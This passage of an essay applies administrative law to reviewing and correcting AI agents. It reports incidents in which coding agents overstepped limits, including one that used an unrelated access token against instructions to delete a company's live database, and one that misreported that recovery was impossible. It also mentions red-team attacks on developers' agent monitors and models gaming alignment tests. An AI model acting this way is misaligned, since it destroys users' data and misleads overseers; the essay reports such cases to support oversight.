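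A complainant also has to know who is responsible. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from knowing which official or institution is responsible for it. A supplier might fully understand why an agent cancelled an order but not know whether to contact the workshop, the company that set up the agent or the developer of its model. Every order should therefore name the firm and a person who receives objections.

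That person needs the authority to reopen the decision or to pass the complaint to someone who can. If the purchasing agent also answers the firm's email, it must not be able to close complaints about its own orders. Passi and Singh advise deployers to set clear procedures for reporting failures and to secure access to the relevant records and an independent review. A deployer that rents its agent needs to put these rights in the contract, because another company may hold the records.

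Finally, complaints need a time limit, or the firm could never treat an order as settled. The limit's starting point matters as much as its length. In *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024), a truck stop that opened in 2018 sued over a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. The Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit for suing the federal government began when the rule first injured the truck stop, not when the agency issued it. Starting the limit at the injury is fairer to people who discover a harm late, but it requires the decision-maker to keep records for longer. If the workshop deletes its logs after six months but accepts complaints for a year, it will receive some complaints it cannot investigate.

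### Who should patrol?

Patrols can find harms that nobody reports and measure how many there are. If random checks uncover 20 faults, and complaints had already revealed four of them, then complaints are catching roughly a fifth of the faults that checkers can recognise. This estimate is slow to produce, because a reviewer who recognises 60% of faults would have to check about 33,000 of the purchasing agent's actions to find 20. It also leaves out faults that both complainants and checkers miss.

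An internal audit unit has the easiest access to people and files. Haim argues that internal efforts to make government decisions more accurate have often succeeded where lawsuits and legislation have not. But internal auditors may hesitate to criticise the people who decide their pay. They should report to the board or the owner instead of the manager who chose the agent, and they should not have helped configure the agent. They should also be able to get independent records, such as bank statements, without asking the team they are auditing.

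Inspectors general have more legal protection. An inspector general works inside a US government department but reports to both its head and Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors access to the department's records and generally bars the department's head from blocking an audit. Inspectors can recommend changes but cannot order them. They are also vulnerable to dismissal. President Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September, a federal judge ruled the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

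Outside auditors can compare many organisations, but they may go easy on a client who pays them and can replace them. After accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor at US listed companies, instead of the managers whose accounts the auditor checks. It also barred auditors from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to the same client. An auditor of AI agents would need similar protection, and should not also be paid to install them.

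A central government office could build up expertise that no single department can afford, and concentrate on the systems that matter most. Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. An office with ten teams, each completing eight audits a year, would need more than five years to examine all 445, and many of the systems would have changed by then. The office would do better to start with systems that have just undergone a major update or drawn complaints.

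Such an office would have trouble staying independent of the president. According to Caputo's article, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended Congress's ability to shield the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president. A new audit office in the executive branch probably could not rely on that protection. An office that answers to Congress, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, would be less exposed to presidential control.

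A workshop with ten employees will not have an audit department, but its outside accountant already compares orders with bank statements. The accountant could also examine a sample of the agent's purchases, as long as he or she reports to the owner.

### What outside reviewers see at AI developers

AI developers have begun to give outside reviewers access, and the terms of that access changed quickly during 2026. The clearest example is Anthropic's work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. These reviews mostly cover models and companies' risk assessments, not agents' individual actions, so they are patrols of the systems behind the agents.

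METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR was still willing to criticise one of these companies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey it relied on.

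Its access was often narrow, though. For a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But reviewers who see only a company's own account are unlikely to discover what it left out.

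On 14 October METR proposed a more demanding arrangement for assessing unreleased models, with internal transcripts and large-scale model access. The next day Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

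In the first review under the new terms, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

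Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but evaluators can also depend on a company in ways that don't involve money. METR says that developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A company could make that work harder by withdrawing its help. Deep access also makes an auditor a target for thieves. METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

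The same list includes work more directly about agents. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Such a test may be more useful than another review of a company's risk report if the company relies on automated monitors to select which runs a person reads.

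### Auditors by 31 December

Outside review of the largest developers is about to become more common. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies made voluntary commitments in September 2026 that Anthropic's summary says include a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist.

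Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them. An auditor's conclusion therefore rests largely on private judgment, which outsiders cannot assess if the evidence is secret. This objection applies much less to a narrow claim, such as that every order in March cost less than 5,000 euros.

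Anthropic's summary of the pledge does not specify what auditors may see. A company could keep to that wording by showing an auditor only documents the company selects, or by giving the auditor nearly the access of an employee. The wording also gives auditors no power to stop a model or compel a correction. Their findings can still prompt action by the company's board or by a regulator with powers under other laws. METR's president, for example, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about incidents involving AI agents. In Bovens's terms, an auditor can help a forum that can impose consequences, but only if the findings reach the forum in enough detail to act on.

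## What can be done when a review finds a fault?

After an auditor finds a fault, someone still has to correct it. A manager who learns that the purchasing agent ordered too much cutting fluid could send the drums back, have the agent decide again, or keep the drums and fix the agent. American courts face a similar choice when they find fault with a government agency's decision, and they have developed rules for it.

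### Cancel it, send it back or leave it alone

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" arbitrary decisions. They usually do this through vacatur, which cancels the decision. In *Matson Navigation Company, Inc. v. Department of Transportation* (2020), a federal trial court in Washington described vacatur as the normal remedy and applied it.

Courts often combine vacatur with remand, which sends a decision back to the agency to reconsider or explain better. *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023) explains why a court does not decide the matter itself. The FDIC, which insures and supervises banks, had removed Harry Calcutt as head of a Michigan bank, barred him from banking and fined him. An appeals court found that the agency had made legal errors, but upheld the penalties because it thought the evidence still supported them. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.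 Under *Chenery*, the appeals court could not uphold the order for reasons of its own, so the FDIC had to reconsider the case.

Sometimes a court sends an agency's decision back but leaves it in force meanwhile, a remedy called remand without vacatur. The usual test comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). The court weighs how serious the defect is, including how much doubt it raises about whether the agency chose correctly, against the disruption of cancelling a decision that the agency might later reinstate. In that case, the commission had charged fees to companies that process uranium but hadn't properly explained why it exempted universities and not them. The judges thought the commission might well find a good explanation, and cancelling the fees would have meant refunding money that it could probably never collect again, so they left the fees in place.

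The same court had earlier asked the commission to explain why it rejected a complaint about an emergency exercise at the Seabrook nuclear plant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the judges left the plant's licence in force because suspending it would have been "immensely disruptive". Daugirdas argues in *Evaluating Remand Without Vacatur* that the remedy is most justified when cancelling a rule would be especially harmful. Its weakness is that an agency that can keep applying its rule has less reason to hurry.

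Courts also leave a decision alone if its mistake was harmless. The Act requires them to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", which means asking whether the error mattered. In the e-cigarette case, the appeals court thought *Calcutt* left little room to find that the FDA's neglect of the marketing plans was harmless. The Supreme Court said the appeals court had read *Calcutt* too broadly and told it to reconsider whether the error was harmless.

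### Who benefits from a cancellation?

American lawyers disagree about whether vacatur cancels a rule for everyone or only for the people who sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a federal court's injunction (an order to act or stop acting) may be no broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. But Lubbers points out in *Universal Injunctions Are Severely Limited, But What About Universal Vacatur?* that a footnote in the ruling left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts vacate agency decisions at all.

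The federal appeals court in Washington has long held that the Administrative Procedure Act allows courts to vacate rules, and that an unlawful rule is ordinarily cancelled for everyone, as Just Security's *Pathways to "universal" relief after Trump v. CASA* explains. The article *Section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act* argues instead that to "set aside" a rule is only to disregard it when deciding the case at hand. Justice Kavanaugh has written in favour of vacatur, and Justice Gorsuch has expressed doubts about it.

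Vacatur has survived so far. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) reports that several lower courts have refused to extend the limit on injunctions to vacatur. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) describes one such ruling. Congress could settle the matter by amending the Act.

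If an AI purchasing agent relied on one wrong stock figure for 12 orders, the firm's manager can cancel all 12, even if only one supplier complained. Finding the other 11 is harder. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that a reviewer who finds a bad record can list the actions that need repair.

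### Choosing a remedy for an agent

The legal remedies have close equivalents for AI agents. A deployer also has two options that a court reviewing a single decision seldom has, because the deployer controls the agent as well as the decision.

| Remedy for the agent | Nearest legal remedy | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the action and roll back its effects | Vacatur | The fault is serious and reversal is cheap |
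| Rerun the decision with the error named | Remand | There is still time for a better decision |
| Leave the result standing while repairing it | Remand without vacatur | Cancelling would do more harm than the fault |
| Record the error and keep the result | Dismissal of a harmless error | The error did not affect the outcome |
| Withdraw a permission | No close equivalent | The agent did something it should not be able to do |
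| Change the instructions or the model | No close equivalent | The same fault is likely to recur |

The best way to handle a particular order changes over time. The order for 30 drums of cutting fluid exceeded the purchasing agent's spending limit and was based on twice the workshop's normal use of five drums a month. The supplier accepts returns for three days.

Suppose the manager notices the fault on the day of the order, before the supplier has sent anything. The fault is serious because the agent ordered the wrong quantity and misjudged its own authority. Cancelling causes little disruption, since the stock will last ten days at the normal rate and the usual supplier delivers in nine. The manager should cancel the order and have a person or the agent decide again.

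Two days later the drums have arrived, and the existing stock will last eight more days. If the manager returns all 30 drums and reorders by standard delivery, the workshop will spend a day without fluid. It makes more sense to keep ten drums, which is two months' supply, and return 20 for a refund of 3,200 euros minus shipping. Courts sometimes do something similar when they cancel only the unlawful part of a rule.

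Once the workshop has used the fluid, the manager can't return it, and a new decision would come too late. The manager can decide whether to approve the overspend in the accounts, and can claim against the supplier if the fluid was defective. Otherwise, the only remedy is to change the agent. The manager could tell it to include delivery in the limit and to check a full year's use, or could set the payment system to refuse anything above 5,000 euros.

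An error is harmless if it did not change the decision. If the agent had misread the new supplier's price of 160 euros a drum as 165, for example, it would still have chosen that supplier, because the next quote was 168. A court would not pursue the mistake further, but the firm should still find out how it happened, because a five-euro error will matter when two quotes are closer together. The firm can also test whether the error was harmless by rerunning the decision with the right price, whereas a court has to infer what an agency would have done.

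### Will the same model think again?

Remand, or sending a decision back, is useful only if the decision-maker reconsiders it. An agency may reach the same result again and give better reasons, as the SEC did after *Chenery*, and a model that can see its first answer may do the same.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about the latitude of cities. A model chose between two answers, received advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and then gave a final answer. The researchers showed the model its first answer in some trials and hid it in others. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it could not. When the advice contradicted the first answer, these rates rose to 39.2% and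 85.0%. When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, the model never changed its answer.

In another test, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its own answer, so it was not simply copying what it saw. A visible first answer therefore makes a model less likely to change its answer when the question is hard, but does not stop it from correcting an obvious mistake.

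The same experiment found the opposite problem too. Someone who is 80% sure of one answer, and hears the other from an adviser who is right 70% of the time, should still be about 63% sure of the first:

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

With an adviser of that quality, switching makes sense only if one's initial confidence was below 70%. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 96%. If its confidence was below 77%, it tended to switch even when the adviser was described as right half the time, which is no better than chance.

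This is awkward for a manager who returns an order with a comment such as "you should have used the usual supplier". If the agent now picks the usual supplier, it may only be deferring to the criticism, which could be wrong. Kumaran and colleagues used quiz questions and models that are now old, and they measured how often answers changed, not how often they improved. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see, so the effect is not limited to one small model.

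Asking a model to revise its work without new information can help or harm. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models. On school mathematics problems, revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.5 percentage points but also turned 19.1% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. A firm that measures only the overall improvement would not notice the correct orders that its agent had made wrong.

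Starting a new session may not help much. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A fresh session that saw only the finished work found 27% of the errors, while a second review in the original session found 23% and raised more false alarms. Song could not show that the fresh session was better than a single review in the original session, which found 28%. An earlier version of the paper claimed that it was, but Song withdrew the claim after discovering that the records of one run might not be unedited model output.

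Models seem less likely to correct their own mistakes than those of others. Song cites *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which found that 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors presented as someone else's. The average "blind spot" rate was 64.5%.

These experiments support rerunning a decision without showing the agent its first answer or the manager's opinion. For the cutting-fluid order, the firm would restore the original inputs, add the full year's usage figures, and run the decision 20 times in a copy of the system that cannot spend money. If the agent chooses ten drums from the usual supplier by express delivery in 18 runs, the manager has good grounds for replacing the order. If it chooses 30 drums again in most runs, either the missing figures made no difference or the model has a fault that affects every run. A person or a different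 model should then decide. Afterwards, the manager could rerun the decision with the error named, to see whether the firm's planned instruction has the intended effect.

Hiding the first order from the agent becomes risky once the goods have arrived, because the agent may buy more if it doesn't know there are 30 drums in the storeroom. The firm should first find out what a sound order would have been, then tell the agent what is in stock and ask what to do with the drums.

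The manager also does not have to send the decision back to the agent. *Calcutt* protects a choice that the legislature gave to the agency, but the firm itself gave the purchasing agent its powers and can take them back at any time. For a single order, it is quicker for the manager to choose the fluid. Rerunning the decision is worth the effort when the same fault affected hundreds of orders, or when the firm wants to know whether its correction works.

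### Making actions reversible

Cancelling an order is easy only if someone has prepared for it. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for running agents that is based on this kind of preparation. The paper argues that people find it much easier to judge what an action did than to check the code before it runs, so an agent could act first and a person could validate the result. To make the risk tolerable, an undo function reverses the action where the software allows it. Where it does not, "damage confinement" limits what the agent can do, for example by letting it read emails but not send them. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse the agent access to a bank account.

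The simplest way to undo an agent's action is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the system saved before the action. Patil and colleagues note that keeping many copies is expensive and suggest saving one at the end of each group of related actions. Restoring a copy also discards every later change. If the agent corrupts the stock database at nine o'clock and staff enter 40 deliveries before anyone notices, restoring the earlier copy will erase those deliveries. Restoring may also remove evidence. According to documentation from the coding company Replit, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverts later edits, database changes and the "AI conversation context". A firm should therefore copy the run record elsewhere before it restores anything.

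A compensating transaction leaves the original action in the history and adds a new one to offset it, such as a refund for a payment. The idea comes from database research in the 1980s. *POLAR* (2026) describes how a later system, SagaLLM, applies it to agents. A language model prepares a compensating action for each step in advance, and if the task fails, the system runs these actions in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model may pick the wrong compensating action or give it the wrong inputs.

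Even the right remedy may not restore what was there before. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can unsend an email, and that reversing one agent's work is difficult when other agents are acting at the same time. If a scheduling agent has already planned a month's machining around the 30 drums, returning them disrupts that schedule.

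Delayed commitment avoids some of this by holding effects back. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built Cordon, a system in which an agent edits a shadow copy of the firm's files, while its messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. When the task is finished, software checks everything together and either releases or discards it. They tested it on 45 tasks designed to end in a breach of policy. Without protection, all 45 did. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 breaches and noticed another five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45.

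The researchers wrote those tasks to test the kind of fault Cordon looks for, such as a secret that leaks through a summary, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how Cordon handles faults they did not anticipate. They promise automatic rollback only for changes within the system. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can only keep the information someone needs to make amends.

The workshop could use a much cruder outbox that holds each order until five in the afternoon. The manager would not have to approve orders in advance, but would have a few hours to cancel them at no cost. Orders would arrive later, which matters when a machine has stopped.

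Such tools are still uncommon in research on long-running agents. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted the live database during a freeze on changes. It told him that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway and suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known which recovery options were available. He wrote in posts quoted by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". Replit's chief executive apologised and promised a refund, and the company began separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. Anyone who needs to know whether an action can be reversed should evidently ask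 the system's provider rather than the agent that caused the damage.

In a worse case, in April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem during routine work in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at the cloud provider Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. The ordinary backups seemed to be gone too, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next day, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

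Railway recovered the database about three days after the deletion, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company keeps separate offsite backups in case of disaster. But the recovery could not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday, and customers could not count on their data being recovered. Less than two weeks earlier, antjanlaban (2026) had reported in *Postgress volume lost* deleting the wrong volume with the same command, and a Railway employee replied that the loss was permanent. Railway has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its website already were.

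The case also shows why withdrawing a permission can be a better remedy than changing an instruction. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but it ran one anyway. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could delete anything in the account. A token limited to managing web addresses would have blocked the deletion whatever command the agent ran.

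In both cases, the data came back because a copy survived. A surviving copy also helped the law professor William Baude in November 2026. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, Claude deleted a year of Baude's lecture notes, but Dropbox still had earlier versions that Claude could not reach. Others may not get their data back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the reported loss of months of work.

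No one can be sure that a backup works until someone has restored it. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how an agent deleted a course platform's database in February 2026. Its author, Alexey Grigorev, found that the visible backups were gone too, and waited 24 hours for Amazon to restore a hidden one. Grigorev no longer lets agents run infrastructure commands. Every night, software now builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the data.

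## Has after-the-fact review changed how institutions behave?

Restoring a database or cancelling an order repairs one mistake, but the organisation may behave no better afterwards. Most of the good evidence on whether review changes conduct comes from human institutions. The strongest studies are of government audits, because researchers could compare places that were audited with similar places that were not. Studies of courts usually lack that comparison.

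### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to resurface a dirt road with government money. Each project normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. Some villages, chosen at random, learned before they bought any materials that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

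Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting estimate of each road's cost with what the village said it had spent. In villages that had not been promised an audit, about 27.7% of the money was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points, or roughly 30%. Other methods of calculation gave reductions of 4.8 to 9.1 points, and the smallest could have been due to chance.

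The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement. Auditors visited some villages during and after construction, and others only afterwards. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups, so the auditors' corrections do not explain the improvement. A review that comes too late to correct anything can still change conduct if people know it is coming.

Even so, almost 20% of the money was missing in villages that were certain of an audit. The auditors found faults in 90% of villages, but these were usually procedural, such as a missing receipt, and seldom enough to prosecute anyone. The audits worked best in villages whose head faced re-election within two years, where the missing share fell to about 6%. Officials who expected an audit also gave their relatives more jobs on the project, which the auditors did not check. Olken suggests they were replacing one kind of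 corruption with another, though relatives may also have been more reliable workers.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. Handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money raised attendance by about 40%, but had little effect on the total amount missing. The invitations did reduce missing wages, because villagers who had worked on the road had a personal reason to ask about their pay, while too little gravel in the road didn't hurt anyone in particular.

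### Audits by lottery in Brazil

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two checking how each municipality used federal money, and the audit office publishes the report. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those being audited for the first time.

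The 8% effect in Brazil is much smaller than Olken's result in Indonesia, a fall of eight percentage points from about 28%. But Olken's study compared villages that faced a far higher chance of an audit with villages that didn't. Both groups in Brazil faced the same chance of a new audit, so the 8% is the lasting effect of a past audit.

Avis and colleagues attribute most of the effect to fear of legal consequences. They estimate that these account for 72% of the fall in corruption, though that figure depends on their model's assumptions. An earlier audit made later legal action 20% more likely. Mayors also seem to have learned from what happened to others. In places with local media, corruption fell by 7.5% for each additional neighbouring municipality that was audited.

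However, the audits did not reduce mismanagement. This matters for AI agents because an agent that bases its order on one unusual month of data is guilty of mismanagement, not theft. Fear of being caught can make a mayor stop taking bribes, but it does not teach anyone to estimate better. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, also found that senior officials in Brazil kept their posts after audits, even where the evidence of corruption was strong.

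Avis and colleagues describe two other studies that help show when audits work. In 2009 the Brazilian audit office warned 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year, and the share of local purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Puerto Rico, audit reports published just before an election briefly reduced corruption, but the effect had faded by later rounds of audits.

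### What agencies do after losing in court

Schuck and Elliott (1990) observe in *To the Chevron Station* that administrative lawyers usually assume a court's ruling controls what the agency does next. They tested this assumption by examining what US agencies did after courts sent decisions back to them. In early results that Elliott presented at a conference, published as *Administrative Law Symposium* (Pierce, Elliott and colleagues, 1989), agencies made a major change after about 35% to 40% of these remands. This was more than Elliott had expected, and the researchers found no other factor that explained the changes. In the remaining cases, an agency may have ignored the court's criticism, or reconsidered properly and still thought it was right.

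Walker and Saywell (2021), in *Remand and Dialogue*, followed 213 immigration cases that courts had returned to the immigration authorities. They had to request the new decisions under freedom-of-information law, which took more than two years and produced heavily redacted documents. The immigrants obtained at least some of the relief they sought in 108 cases (50.7%) and lost outright in 44 (20.7%), including nine in which they did not appear; the rest ended in other ways. These figures suggest that reconsideration is often more than a formality, but they do not isolate the effect of the courts, since judges send back the decisions that look weakest.

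An agency can also delay its response to a court ruling. Glicksman and Hammond (2017), in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, describe air-pollution rules that a court returned to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) without cancelling them or setting a deadline. The EPA took fifteen years to reissue them. But it responded within a year, before a new president could take office, when the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it should have considered costs before regulating power-plant emissions. Glicksman and Hammond suspect that an agency's speed depends partly on whether it and the president want to keep the policy.

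Few agency decisions reach a court. The immigration authorities make nearly 300,000 final decisions a year, while federal appeals courts decide about 5,000 immigration cases, less than 2% of that number. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that courts had reviewed only 8% of the EPA's 90 rules on toxic air pollutants. Court review can therefore have a large effect only if agencies apply its lessons to decisions that nobody challenges.

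After-the-fact review appears to have changed how some agencies behave. In an earlier study by one of the *Remand and Dialogue* researchers, officials at a dozen agencies described how they respond to court rulings. Several said they issue new guidance, train staff and discuss the rulings at meetings. Walker and Saywell argue that courts encourage this by returning a bad decision instead of correcting it themselves, because an agency that has to redo careless work has a reason to do it properly the first time. In Britain, the Nuffield Foundation's *Report challenges Government criticism of judicial review* quotes researchers who found that public bodies had made improvements even after winning in court. Both findings deserve some caution, because the American officials were describing their own agencies and the British researchers were arguing against restrictions on judicial review.

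An agency may also work differently when it expects a review. At the 1989 conference, a former EPA employee recalled that a 1972 ruling had let the agency's lawyers send shoddy rules back to the engineers and tell them to at least correct the maths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought such effects were huge. Elliott thought politics explained more of the change than courts did, and said the effect of expected review was "very hard to study."

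### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how people can win individual reviews without changing the system. From 2015 the government used software to look for overpaid welfare recipients. The scheme often took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the benefits paid. But eligibility depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

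Suppose someone earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging the year's income gives 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The software could then treat a correct benefit payment as an overpayment, and the government would demand it back.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that income averaging alone could not establish a debt, and other members reached the same conclusion. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, because decisions at that level were unpublished and did not bind the government in other cases. The government could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions, but it accepted the losses and kept using the method. It conceded the point only in November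 2019, in a Federal Court case. When a judge of that court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.7 billion dollars from about 433,000 people.

The fault the reviewers had found was in the scheme's method, so one correction could have fixed every case. But the tribunal had no power to order that correction, and the officials who could order it had reasons to keep the scheme going. Similarly, a firm might refund every supplier who complains about an order its AI agent cancelled, but never change the instruction that causes the cancellations. If few suppliers complain, refunds may cost the firm less than a correction.

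Engstrom (2024) writes in *The Automated State* that challenges to individual benefit decisions are well known to do little to fix systemic problems. Michigan's unemployment system, for example, wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud and gave them only a few days to respond. Haim cites the US disability insurance programme, which lawsuits and repeated reforms failed to improve.

Internal review, which Haim prefers, can fail too. Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus, whom Engstrom and Haim both cite, studied the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Board had a team check a random sample of draft decisions and tell the judges about legal errors. This made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed or how often the decisions were overturned. The researchers blamed the programme's design, because the Board also used the checks to report its accuracy, so finding more errors would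 have made its own performance look worse. A manager whose bonus depends on the purchasing agent's accuracy score would have the same reason to overlook doubtful orders.

### Can appeals improve content moderation?

Social media platforms use software for much of their content moderation, so they resemble deployers of AI agents more closely than a court or a village does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires most platforms to let users challenge a moderation decision free of charge, and platforms may not use software alone to decide these challenges. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Platforms must also report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse.

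A reversal rate shows that appeals restore some posts, but not whether the platform moderates better afterwards. Suppose a platform removes a million posts in a month, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 6,000. It has reversed 30% of the appealed removals but only 0.6% of all removals. The true error rate could be well above 0.6%, since many users never appeal, and is probably below 30%, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

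If the platform reverses another 6,000 decisions the next month for the same reason, it is correcting errors without learning from them. A fall to 3,000 could mean that the software improved, the staff became stricter, or users gave up. To find out, the platform would have to recheck random samples of all its removals from before and after the software change.

### The cost of demanding review

Review can also make institutions worse. In 1992 the legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that strict court review was "ossifying" American rulemaking. Agencies that expect a court to examine every detail spend years preparing each rule, write long documents to protect themselves, and avoid making or revising rules. At the 1989 conference, Peter Strauss cited a court that sent back a complex car-safety rule because of a problem with a test dummy's neck.

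Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee later tested the thesis on several decades of federal rules and found little evidence that ossification was serious or widespread. This is a good reason to doubt the strongest versions of McGarity's claim. But data on how many rules agencies issue, and how fast, can't show which rules officials never proposed or how much of the paperwork was defensive.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo places this problem in a longer history. Governments need expert agencies to deal with complicated technology, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to understand what it does. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". Lawmakers and courts have responded by requiring more records and explanations, which make each decision easier to review but the whole system slower and harder to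 follow. A recent change to a single number, the US limit on fine-particle pollution, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page introduction.

Demanding more explanation would hardly slow down an AI agent, which can write a 200-page justification for a glove order in minutes, but it would give the reviewer much more to read. Caputo hopes that AI can help overseers search and summarise such records, but then the overseers have to trust another AI system to do this accurately. It is probably better to require the agent to record only a few facts that somebody will check.

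The people who deploy agents could still become overcautious. If a manager is blamed for each of an agent's mistakes but gets no credit for the money it saves, the manager's safest choice is to cut the agent's spending limit from 5,000 euros to 100. The firm would have fewer faulty orders to review, but the agent would be much less useful. A fair review would count the savings as well as the mistakes.

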